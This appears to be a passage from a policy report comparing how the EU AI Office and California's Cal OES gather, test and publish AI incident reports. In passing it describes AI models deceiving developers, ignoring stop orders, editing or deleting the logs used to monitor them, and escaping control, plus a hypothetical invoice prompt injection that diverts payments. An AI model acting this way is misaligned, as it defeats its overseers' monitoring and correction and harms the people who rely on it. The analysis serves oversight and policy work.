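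The office can buy some expertise. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract covers the safety and security of AI agents. Outside testers could help the office reproduce an incident, which is often the best way to check a developer's explanation of it.

The European Commission requires developers to submit model notifications, serious-incident reports, safety frameworks and Model Reports through a single platform, EU SEND. This makes it easier to compare an incident with the relevant Model Report and see whether the developer predicted that kind of failure. EU SEND is a tool for delivering documents securely, so analysts still need a database to search and count what the documents contain.

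### People and money at Cal OES

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that runs the portal, already works to protect public bodies from cyberattacks. This experience suits the incidents of 2026, most of which involved break-ins, but is less useful for judging a company's summary of biological risk. The AI Office's safety unit may have a milder form of the same imbalance, given Virkkunen's description of its staff.

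Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page gives no budget or number of staff positions for the work. The legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection marked SB 53 as having fiscal effects, meaning that it would cost the state something. If the estimate above is roughly right, analysing the reports would cost less than one salary.

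Cal OES has hired at least one person who has worked on the subject. Michael Chen, previously at the University of Oxford, helped to write *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, which covers the triage of incident information. He has since moved to Cal OES, but the report doesn't give his role there.

### Powers to ask and to test

Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only approach developers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Much of this contact took the form of "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini. Such talks may be franker than written answers, but they are harder to compare because each conversation follows the concerns of one company and the officials present.

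Article 91 of the AI Act now lets the Commission require a developer to provide its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If Tessel, the invented developer whose model muted a cold store's alarms, had not named the cloud company that hosted the agent, the office could have demanded the name.

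A request has to concern compliance, so the office might struggle to justify a questionnaire meant only to study the industry. But it can ask each developer how many incidents it detected and how it decided which ones to report, because both questions bear on the duty to report serious incidents. An analyst can then compare the answers and learn much the same things.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, especially after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

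The office can investigate systemic risks without suspecting any particular developer, so it can evaluate models across the industry to help check whether incidents are going unreported. Suppose three developers report that their agents ignored an order to stop. The office could run the same fifty tests on their models and on five models whose developers had reported nothing. If those five ignored the order just as often, the missing reports would suggest poor monitoring or a narrow reading of the law.

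Access may still be slow, because fines give companies a reason to cooperate but can't change US export rules. According to The New Indian Express, it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

The Commission's power to interview AI companies' staff seems narrower than some news coverage implied. McNeil reported that it could interview employees during investigations, but Mondaq ties interviews and inspections to Article 75a, which covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a product that a developer builds on its own model. On that reading, the office could question engineers about an agent their company sells, but would have to rely on documents and tests to examine the underlying model.

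| Power | AI Office | Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| Read reports | Yes | Must review developers' incident reports, may review the public's |
| Demand further information | Yes, under Article 91 | None stated |
| Test a model | Yes, under Article 92 | None stated |
| Inspect premises and interview staff | For AI systems it supervises directly | None stated |
| Penalize a refusal to answer | The Commission can fine the developer | None stated; only the Attorney General can sue over breaches of SB 53 |

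Cal OES can still send a developer questions, and most large companies would probably answer them, but a company that didn't would not clearly have broken SB 53. Suppose two developers each report that a model deceived them, and only one explains how it found out. An official who wanted to know whether both had used the same kind of monitoring would have to rely on the other developer to answer voluntarily.

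An earlier version of the bill included independent audits starting in 2030, which the Assembly committee lists among the provisions that legislators dropped to meet opponents' concerns. Cal OES could have compared the auditors' findings with the companies' summaries. California's November recommendations propose outside auditors, who could provide such findings before 2030 if the Legislature agrees.

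The Attorney General can investigate, as in the OpenAI case, and may compel a company to disclose facts that no form would have captured. But once an investigation leads to a lawsuit, the company's lawyers will review every answer before the state sees it. Asking eight developers routine questions would be a better way to learn whether the 80 or so losses of control alleged at OpenAI were unusual.

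### The information requests of August 2026

On 1 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that the AI Office had used Article 91 for the first time, sending requests to more than 30 companies, which it did not name. The requests covered the safety and security of models, and copyright, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Borak reported that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, which is more likely than Mondaq's date of 29 August because the news was out by the 26th.

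Virkkunen described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered:

- how companies protect their models, including the physical infrastructure, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- how they deal with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor a model's use after its release.

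These topics are about safeguards. Her description does not mention a count of incidents, which the Commission requested from OpenAI and Anthropic more than two months later.

Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU. That difference is reasonable, because other developers do not have Article 55 duties. A bigger obstacle to comparing providers is that the safety request did not go to all of them. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some.

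Euractiv and Mondaq both report that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests. Mondaq reports that these companies had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Far fewer companies may therefore have received safety questions, although some reports, including Arab48's, describe more than 30 companies as answering them.

Suppose twelve developers have models with systemic risk. The office already talks regularly to five of them and sends the questionnaire to the other seven. Four of the seven reply that they let outside evaluators test models before release. The office cannot conclude that about 57% of the industry allows this, because the five developers it left out are probably different from the rest. It may know their practices from meetings, but to include them in the count it would have to go through the notes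 and decide whether "access" meant a week with the finished model or a month with a version that had no safeguards.

Sending every developer in the class the same short questionnaire on the same day would solve most of this. Companies that had already explained their practices might object to repeating themselves, and they would have a legal argument because authorities may request only the data strictly necessary for their task. The office could address this objection by filling in the answers it already had and asking those companies to confirm or correct them.

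Mätzler notes that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that does not answer can expect a second request before it faces a fine. By October, Regnier was saying that the rules had already forced developers to give regulators information, but he declined to describe it.

### Cooperation with other bodies

The AI Office can get help with cyber incidents from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA supports the Commission department to which the office belongs, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández. ENISA could recognise when ordinary hackers are already using a weakness described in an AI incident report, which an analyst who saw only developers' filings would miss.

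Cooperation outside the EU is at an earlier stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has called for national AI safety organisations to cooperate more closely. The EU also backs a proposal by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body could compare incidents that different governments know about. However, the US government opposes international regulation, and most of the developers are American.

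The AI Office's most useful foreign partner may be the UK's AI Security Institute. When models from Anthropic and OpenAI interacted during the institute's tests in July 2026, it had the logs of both. The AI Office has the developers' confidential files, so each has evidence the other lacks. The office could use the institute's test results to decide which part of a Model Report to question, even if it could not share the report in return.

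Virkkunen called for cooperation among national organisations, but Cal OES is a state office. The Californian center does, however, pay for public bodies in the state to join the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a US network for sharing information about cyber threats. If a developer reported that its agents were exploiting a flaw in common software, the center could use the network to warn county governments about the flaw without naming the developer.

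The EU AI Office and Cal OES could also make their counts comparable without exchanging confidential reports. Each could use a shared manual to classify the same 20 invented incidents. If they labelled three differently, they could discuss those and revise the manual before applying it to real reports. For a real incident that affects both places, the developer could send Cal OES a copy of the fuller report it had filed with the AI Office.

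## Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel, a group of 60 outside experts set up under Article 68 of the AI Act, can also warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, whether or not the developer has reported anything. The Act calls this formal warning a "qualified alert". Panel members are not assigned to particular companies, so the panel is well placed to notice a weakness that several developers share. But the Act's wording on alerts refers to one model at a time.

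### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. If there are suitable applicants, each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway must have between one and three members. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60, which reserved 48 seats for these nationals.

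According to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025), the quotas came from the member states, whose approval the regulation needed. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have a suitable expert in advanced AI. He suggested using an exception that lets the European Commission leave a country out if filling its quota would reduce the panel's expertise. In the end, every EU country got a seat. The Commission's list has 49 members from the EU, Iceland and Norway, and 11 from elsewhere. The members include Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code of Practice's safety chapter. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland.

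During their term, members may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. They must also publicly declare any interests that might compromise it, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. Someone who left a developer a month before joining the panel would not break the ban, but would have to declare any remaining interest. Zenner wanted outside evaluators on the panel because they have direct experience of finding risks in advanced models, but developers pay some of these organisations for their tests. The regulation does not specify whether a contract with a member's employer counts as a contract with the member.

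Panel members don't have to be independent of the AI Office. Alessandro Abate, the office's lead scientific adviser since July 2026, was still listed as a member on 5 November. If he can still vote, one of the 60 people who decide whether to send an alert also works for the office that receives it.

The panel started late. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until its own enforcement powers began a year later. But applications stayed open until mid-September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), and the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments only on 1 June 2026, ten months into that period. The panel may not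 have been able to send a formal alert in the remaining two months either, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article on alerts took effect. In 2025, the Commission evidently thought alerts could begin earlier.

### From a suspicion to a decision

Under *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" one of two things:

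- a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level";
- a general-purpose model meets the conditions for the Act's top class, models with systemic risk.

The first ground requires a specific danger, so a general worry that agents are becoming harder to control would not be enough. But the panel needs only a reasonable suspicion of one, so it can issue an alert before anyone is hurt and before a developer has a serious incident to report.

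The second ground can help the Commission reach developers that don't report to it. Suppose a company estimates that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold, and doesn't notify the Commission. If panel members test the model and find that it matches the most advanced ones, they can send an alert. The Commission could then designate the model as posing systemic risk, and the company would have to report serious incidents.

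Any member can start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office. The work would probably be unpaid, because the European Commission pays members only for tasks the office has requested. If at least three members want to question outsiders, the chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise a hearing. This would reveal that the panel is collecting evidence, because the secretariat must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions.

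Sending the alert requires a simple majority of all members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. If 40 members vote and 30 are in favour, the alert fails even though it has three-quarters of the votes cast. The panel's rules may make a majority easier to reach, because the regulation allows for a silence procedure, in which members who don't object normally count as agreeing.

The alert must give the provider's contact point and explain the facts and the panel's reasons for sending it, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. It sends the alert through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it.

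The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It can ask the panel for more information before it decides, in which case the alert counts as incomplete until the panel answers, and the two weeks then restart. For example, if the panel sends an alert on 1 March, receives a question on 12 March and answers on 26 March, the office has until 9 April.

The office must then decide whether to use the powers in Articles 91 to 93, which let the Commission demand information, evaluate the model and request corrective measures from the developer. If it decides to use any of them, it must first inform the AI Board, and the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise on the measures. If it uses none, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to give the panel reasons.

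The Commission can use most of these powers without an alert. In practice, an alert mainly forces a prompt decision on a suspicion that a busy official might otherwise put off addressing.

### Whether one alert can cover several developers

Both grounds for an alert in Article 90 refer to "a general-purpose AI model", and the alert must name the contact point of "the provider". On a literal reading, each alert therefore covers one company's model.

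This strict reading is open to doubt. Article 68, as artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises it, tasks the panel with alerting the office to risks from general-purpose models, in the plural, although it refers back to Article 90 for how to do so. Legal texts often use the singular to include the plural. The required contents of an alert are a minimum, so the panel could list three contact points instead of one. No known alert sets a precedent, so the question remains open.

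Suppose in May 2027 some panel members find that hidden text in an invoice can make an AI agent pay the wrong bank account. They try 50 such invoices on agents built on models from Tessel, Orrin and Brask, the invented developers from earlier examples. The trick works 46 times on Tessel's model, 41 times on Orrin's and 9 times on Brask's. Accounting firms across the EU use all three. The members could propose one alert for all three models or one for each. They plan to send any approved alerts on 1 June.

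| | One alert on three models | Three alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 31 in a single vote | 31 for each alert |
| Effect of the weaker evidence on Brask | Could sink or delay the whole alert | Affects only Brask's alert |
| Decision due if the office asks about Brask on 10 June and gets an answer on 1 July | 15 July for all three | 15 June for Tessel and Orrin, 15 July for Brask |
| Evidence that the weakness is shared | In the alert itself | Only if each alert mentions the other two |

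Three alerts with the same annex are probably the best choice. They fit the literal wording, and Tessel and Orrin would not have to wait for the question about Brask to be resolved. The panel could use the annex to set out all 150 trials and ask the office to investigate the three models together. Without the annex, the office might treat the alerts as reports of three separate minor bugs.

Separate alerts work here because each model is dangerous by itself, but they would work badly if the danger came from the combination. Suppose a payment network has agents from all three developers check every invoice, and pays when at least two approve. If only Tessel's agent could be fooled, the other two would outvote it, but all three share the weakness, so a single forged invoice can get past the check. An alert about Tessel alone would describe a model whose mistakes the others normally catch, and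 the office could reasonably conclude that it posed no risk at Union level. The panel would have to argue that the three models pose the risk together, which is hard to fit under the singular phrase "a general-purpose AI model".

The test breaches at several firms in 2026 would raise a similar difficulty, since part of the danger came from a contractor's test environment. For such cases, the panel can write an opinion or recommendation under Article 68. The document doesn't have to be about one model, and the secretariat must publish it unless publication would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. But the two-week deadline applies only to alerts, so the office could take much longer to act on an opinion. In the payment example, the panel could send three alerts to get a quick decision and an opinion to explain why the models were more dangerous together.

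### What the panel can see

The European Commission's regulation lets panel members ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a developer, but they have no general right to read the incident reports and Model Reports that developers send to the office.

The request must come from a rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a task, and at least a third of the members (20 on a full panel) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The office has two weeks to process a complete request. It can refuse, but must give reasons, and it regularly reports its decisions to the AI Board. If it agrees, the Commission demands the documents from the developer. Only the rapporteur and the two members helping with the task may see them, for a limited time.

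At least 28 of the 31 members needed to send an alert would therefore vote on documents they had not read. They could rely on what their three colleagues could tell them without breaching confidentiality, but a cautious member might well abstain, which has the same effect as voting against.

Members who start an alert on their own initiative may have trouble getting documents. Only an appointed rapporteur can request them, and the Commission "may" appoint one but doesn't have to. An alert the Commission would rather not receive might have to rest on public evidence and the members' own tests.

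The requirement to show necessity also makes it hard to search for patterns. An expert who suspects that several companies' incidents have a common cause would want to read all the reports, but can't easily show which ones are necessary before reading them. The office may be able to help by sharing reports it already holds, since panel members have signed confidentiality declarations and the regulation does not forbid such sharing. But the regulation's procedure covers only documents that the Commission demands at the panel's request, so the panel depends on the office's willingness to share any others.

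The Commission can also appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must then take that member off any current panel task where the evaluation could compromise their independence, so the panel might have to do those tasks without the person who knows the model best.

### The alerts so far

As of late November 2026, no qualified alert was publicly known, but the panel had discussed the summer's incidents. It held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and self-improving AI systems. Virkkunen told the members about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

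Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's account does not mention similar questions for Google or Meta, although Virkkunen had named both at the meeting. She also told journalists in November that she knew of incidents at companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, ECO reported.

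The lack of a public alert is only weak evidence that the panel has not sent one, because the regulation does not require the secretariat to publish alerts. But the panel has probably not sent one about these incidents. The Commission has said that the panel contributed questions to the two requests, and if an alert had prompted the requests, the Commission would have had good reason to mention it.

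If the panel issued no alert, its members may still have seen danger. The Commission already knew about the main incidents and was using its powers, so an alert would have added little. Suggesting questions was also quicker than getting 31 votes for an alert.

An alert might be more useful while a model is still being tested and has not yet caused an incident, but it is unclear whether the panel could send one then. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told reporters the Act's rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that view, the panel might have to wait until an unreleased model had escaped before sending an alert about it.

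A separate UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, has already published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the brief warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The EU panel could use an opinion to give a similar warning about how the industry trains its models.

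The EU panel began planning its own work at its first in-person meeting, on 23 November. The European Commission lists the topics as evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. Because the panel has divided the work by risk rather than by company, it could compare all the developers in an opinion on loss of control, if the AI Office gives the rapporteur enough of their reports.

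## California's annual anonymized summary

From 1 January 2027, section 22757.13(g) of California's Business and Professions Code requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. This is the only document that SB 53 requires anyone to compile from several developers' incident reports. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, can choose whether to write an opinion on the whole industry, and would need the AI Office to give it the documents. With perhaps five to eight companies filing in California, there may be very little to aggregate, and any total of one would reflect a single company's incident.

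### Whether the report will be public

SB 53 doesn't expressly require Cal OES to publish the report, but it requires Cal OES to send it to the Legislature "pursuant to Section 9795", which does require publication. An earlier draft would have required the Attorney General to "publish" a yearly summary of all incident and whistleblower reports, according to a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis. The final text uses "produce" and "transmit" instead.

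*Government Code section 9795*, as published by Public.Law, requires a state agency to send its report electronically to an officer of each house and to the Legislative Counsel, who keeps a public list of such reports. The agency must also post the report on its own website. Individual legislators automatically receive only a summary of at most one page and must request the rest. Many of them will probably read only the summary, so it matters a great deal which numbers Cal OES includes in it.

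The provision has a small drafting flaw. In Counsel Stack's copy, it cites "Section 9795" without naming the Government Code, and a bare section number normally refers to the code it appears in. A court would probably still read this as section 9795 of the Government Code, because that section covers reports to the Legislature and SB 53 names the Government Code in a parallel provision for the Attorney General.

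The state's register of agency reports also lists the document as a report to the Legislature. The entry, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. In August 2026, neither that entry nor Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page showed a filing. Cal OES seems to post its reports on that page, though not always quickly. For example, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's report on its activities in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024 is listed under 2025.

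Nor is any official count of the filings under SB 53 publicly known.

### What Cal OES can leave out

The yearly report covers incidents, so it doesn't have to mention the internal-use summaries. Even if every large developer told Cal OES that risk from its internal models was rising, the report could omit this.

The summary also covers only what Cal OES has reviewed "since the preceding report". Cal OES has no deadline for reviewing developers' incident reports, and it need not review those from the public. If an incident happens on 20 December 2026, the developer reports it on 4 January 2027 and Cal OES reviews that report in February, the incident would belong in the summary due in January 2028.

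The summary might leave out two kinds of filing, because neither is clearly "information about critical safety incidents". SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below its compute threshold, but it defines a critical safety incident as one involving a frontier model. Cal OES could also decide, after reviewing a filing, that the event didn't qualify. Both kinds of filing could show the Legislature what the definition misses.

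Finally, Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that another law prohibits it from disclosing. When it passes individual reports to other officials, it only has to "strongly consider" such risks. Some omissions are sensible, such as leaving out a description of a monitoring flaw that the developer hasn't fixed, but Cal OES doesn't have to indicate that it has left anything out. By contrast, SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, requires developers that redact their own published safety documents to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can.

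The omissions matter because the public cannot request the underlying reports. CalMatters (2025) expected the yearly report to clarify how far AI models can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but noted that the public would not learn which models pose the threat.

### Seven reports from four developers

Suppose four fictional developers, Tessel, Orrin, Brask and Calder, are the only ones with frontier models. In one year they file seven reports, which Cal OES sorts by incident type and by whether the model was in internal use.

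| Type of incident | Internal use | Other use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer | 3 (Tessel 2, Orrin 1) | 1 (Brask) | 4 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 2 (Tessel 1, Orrin 1) | 2 |
| Weight theft or tampering | 0 | 1 (Calder) | 1 |
| Catastrophic harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Removing the companies' names may not be enough to anonymize this table. Anyone who already knows about the theft of Calder's weights would recognise its entry. Statisticians often deal with this by setting a minimum cell size and hiding any count below it. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum. If Cal OES chose three, it would hide every 1 and 2. It would also have to hide the total of four deception reports, or a reader could subtract the three from internal use and recover Brask's one.

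| Type of incident | Internal use | Other use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer | 3 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Loss of control | 0 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Weight theft or tampering | 0 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Catastrophic harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The table no longer gives the type of four of the seven incidents, but a reader can still work out some of what is hidden. The three hidden numbers in the "Other use" column must each be 1 or 2, and they add up to four, so two of them are 1 and the other is 2.

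If Cal OES adopted a stricter rule requiring at least three developers per number, only the zeros and the total of seven would remain. The three reports of deception in internal use came from only two developers, so Cal OES would have to hide that 3 and the column total below it. It would also have to hide the 4, since 7 − 4 would reveal the 3. Requiring at least five reports per number would have the same effect.

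Companies' own disclosures undo much of the remaining protection. If Cal OES publishes the second table, and Tessel has already announced that its model twice hid its actions while writing the company's software, readers can assign two of the three internal reports to Tessel. If Brask and Calder have also each said they found no such behaviour in internal use, the third must be Orrin's, even though Orrin has said nothing.

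Such disclosures are common. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts within days of the one at OpenAI. OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of concerning behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Victims also publish details. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions by its attacker, according to KQED. If SB 53 had covered that attack, an entry in the summary that mentioned July and 17,000 actions would have identified OpenAI to anyone who had followed the news.

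How much this matters depends on what "anonymized" means, and SB 53 doesn't define it. It could mean that Cal OES must remove companies' names, or that nobody should be able to work them out. The weaker meaning seems more plausible, because the Legislature knew that the law would cover few companies and still wanted a yearly report. The stronger meaning would leave the report nearly empty, and Cal OES could publish less the more openly companies disclosed their incidents. There is still a case for caution, because SB 53 requires only "a short and plain statement" of each incident, and developers may write shorter ones if they expect to recognise themselves in the report.

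### Pooling, ranges and narratives

One remedy is to pool several years of reports. Three years like the one above would produce 21 reports, and every number in the table would be zero or at least three. But if all three thefts were from Calder, that number would still describe one company. The first three-year table would arrive in January 2029, when many of the models in it would be out of date. Overlapping periods could also reveal figures for single years. If the table for 2026–2028 shows three thefts and the one for 2027–2029 shows five, 2029 had two more than 2026, and anyone who knows the figure for 2026 can work out the figure for 2029.

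Cal OES could publish ranges every year, such as "1–4" each for deceptions, losses of control and thefts, and "5–9" for all incidents. This would hide the exact numbers but make trends much harder to see. Thefts could rise from one to four without changing the table, while a rise in deceptions from four to five would move them into the next range. A range that starts at 1 also confirms that at least one theft happened, which may be all that a journalist with a tip about Calder needs.

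Merging the small categories works better here. Cal OES could report four cases of deception and three other incidents. Each number would cover three developers, and the only information lost about incident type would be how many of the other three were theft and how many were loss of control. Cal OES would still have to leave out the split between internal and other use, because only two developers reported incidents from internal use.

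Short narratives without names, like those aviation authorities publish, would be the most useful to other developers. Cal OES could write, for example: "A model doing software work inside a company deleted entries from the logs used to monitor it. The developer noticed when it compared them with a second set of logs." This leaves out the date, model and company, but another developer could still use it to check that same afternoon whether its own model can edit its logs. Narratives can't show trends, and the details that make one useful sometimes also identify the company. A cause found at two or more developers is safer to describe than a single incident, and is more likely to apply across the industry.

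### A report of zero incidents

The first report may well contain no critical safety incidents. The best-known incidents of 2026 aren't known to have injured anyone, and Cal OES considered even the attack on Hugging Face below the reporting threshold.

A zero would put a rough upper limit on how often qualifying incidents happen, but the limit depends on how many of them reach Cal OES. If incidents happen independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, and each has a probability *p* of reaching Cal OES, then:

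**probability of zero reports = e^(−λp)**

The chance of a zero falls to about 5% when *λp* is 3, so a zero is unlikely if incidents average more than 3 / *p* a year.

| Share of qualifying incidents that reach Cal OES | A zero makes this average unlikely |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 3 a year |
| 50% | More than 6 a year |
| 20% | More than 15 a year |
| 6% | More than 50 a year |

The last row uses the median reporting rate for adverse drug reactions across the studies Hazell and Shakir reviewed. That rate is probably too low for AI developers, but CalMatters noted in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, that a Stanford group had found only three of 13 companies regularly reporting incidents.

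If the summary reported zero incidents, readers would learn nothing about events outside the legal definition. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". A legislator who compared that number with an official zero would have good reason to think that the definition misses most of what worries the state. This would be useful to know in January 2027, when legislators may be considering the Governor's proposal to expand incident reporting. But a lobbyist could cite the same zero as evidence that wider reporting is unnecessary.

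If Cal OES reports zero incidents, it could make that figure much more informative by also reporting how many filings it received. The Legislature would learn little if there were no filings. But if Cal OES had received twelve and judged them all below the threshold, the Legislature would learn that companies were looking for incidents and reporting doubtful ones, and could ask what the twelve had in common.

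### The Attorney General's summary of whistleblower reports

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also produce a yearly report on the whistleblower reports reviewed from developers' employees. SB 53 again requires the information to be anonymized and aggregated, and section 9795 makes this report public too. The same limits apply to its contents, and the Attorney General must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

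This report could reveal incidents that developers didn't report. Suppose Cal OES counts two critical safety incidents in a year, and the Attorney General counts six employees who say their company failed to report one. The six might be mistaken or describing the same event, but the Legislature would have reason to doubt Cal OES's count. It would see the discrepancy only if the Attorney General sorted the complaints by subject, which the law doesn't require.

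A low number of employee reports to the Attorney General would be as ambiguous as a low number of incidents. SB 53 also protects employees who take concerns to a federal authority or to certain colleagues, such as those with authority to investigate, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. The Attorney General's count doesn't include concerns raised only through these routes. A company could have no reports in the count because it handles problems well or because its staff are afraid to speak.

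The Attorney General's summary of whistleblower reports is harder to anonymize than Cal OES's summary, and a failure would hurt an individual employee. SB 53's main whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, perhaps a few dozen people at a company. If the summary mentioned one complaint about falsified biological tests, managers might be able to narrow the source to four or five people. The law bans retaliation, but an employee would still have to prove it. The Attorney General should use broader categories than Cal OES, such as "failure to report" and "false statements", and leave out any that contain only one or two complaints.

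The earlier draft would have put incidents and complaints in a single summary. The two offices could still agree on matching categories and publish on the same day. They would also need to compare their files before publishing, because an event that both a developer and its employee had reported would otherwise appear in both documents with nothing to connect the entries.

### A useful report under the present law

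Cal OES can produce a good report without a new law. It already has most of the information below, and it could ask for the rest by adding questions to its form, although developers might not have to answer them.

| Field | Source | Protection for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received, reviewed and found to qualify, with the public's counted separately | Cal OES's records | Totals only |
| Year in which the incidents happened | Dates on the form | Merge years with few incidents |
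| Type of incident | Reasons given on the form | Merge small categories |
| Internal or other use | The form | Keep separate from type, and omit if too few developers |
| Share of reports filed within 15 days of discovery | An added question about the date of discovery | One figure for all developers |
| How developers discovered the incidents | An added question | Broad categories |
| Causes found at two or more developers | Descriptions and follow-up questions | Narrative without names or dates |
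| Number of incidents with details left out, and the legal grounds | Cal OES's records | No description of the details |

Cal OES could also state how many internal-use summaries it received and how many it expected. SB 53 restricts access to the summaries, but these counts would not reveal their contents and would help answer the Assembly's question about whether companies are complying.

For the seven invented reports, the one-page summary that goes to every legislator could read:

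"Developers sent us seven incident reports this year, all describing critical safety incidents. Four involved a model that deceived its developer. The other three involved stolen weights or a loss of control, and each injured at least one person. Six of the seven reports arrived on time. At two developers, a model could edit the logs used to monitor it, and we advise all developers to check for this. We left out details of one incident to protect a developer's cybersecurity."

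## What the EU AI Office makes public

The AI Act does not appear to require a yearly summary of serious incidents involving general-purpose models, even an anonymized one like California's. The AI Office can keep what it learns from developers' reports to itself. Most of what the public knows about the reports comes from Commission spokespeople answering journalists' questions. The Act and the Code of Practice do require some other documents to be published, including a list of models with systemic risk that would help outsiders judge whether the right companies are reporting.

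### What the rules require

| Document | Who produces it | Duty to publish | What had appeared by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of models with systemic risk | Commission | Yes, under Article 52 | No known list |
| Summary of a model's training content | Every developer of a general-purpose model | Yes, under Article 53 | Incomplete, since the AI Office had to ask more than 30 companies about missing summaries |
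| Shortened safety framework and Model Reports | Signatories of the Code | Only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Some companies' own versions, including OpenAI's |
| Decisions to fine a developer | Commission | No express duty | No known fine |
| Yearly review of banned practices and high-risk uses | Commission | It must go to the European Parliament and the Council | A report, published by June 2026 |
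| Totals or summaries of serious-incident reports | AI Office | None | Only spokespeople's answers about single cases |

The yearly review is the Act's closest equivalent to California's report, but it covers a different subject. In it, the Commission considers whether to change the lists of prohibited AI practices and high-risk uses, according to *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a notice on a Portuguese government website. Incidents at model developers are not directly relevant to either list. The original Act also schedules broader evaluations from 2028, including an evaluation of the AI Office's powers. The Commission could include incident figures in those evaluations, but by then the attack on Hugging Face would be about two years old.

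Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine developers, provides for informing the AI Board of fines but does not expressly require the Commission to publish them. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires the Commission to publish its main decisions, including the companies' names and any penalties. The Commission would probably announce a large fine under the AI Act anyway, because fines are partly meant to deter other companies.

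Most of the office's work may never reach that stage, because the office prefers technical compliance dialogues to its formal powers, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* confirms. When a dialogue succeeds, the company changes its practices and the Commission has no decision to publish. So even if the Commission announced every fine, the public would see only the cases that dialogue had failed to resolve.

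### The missing list of models

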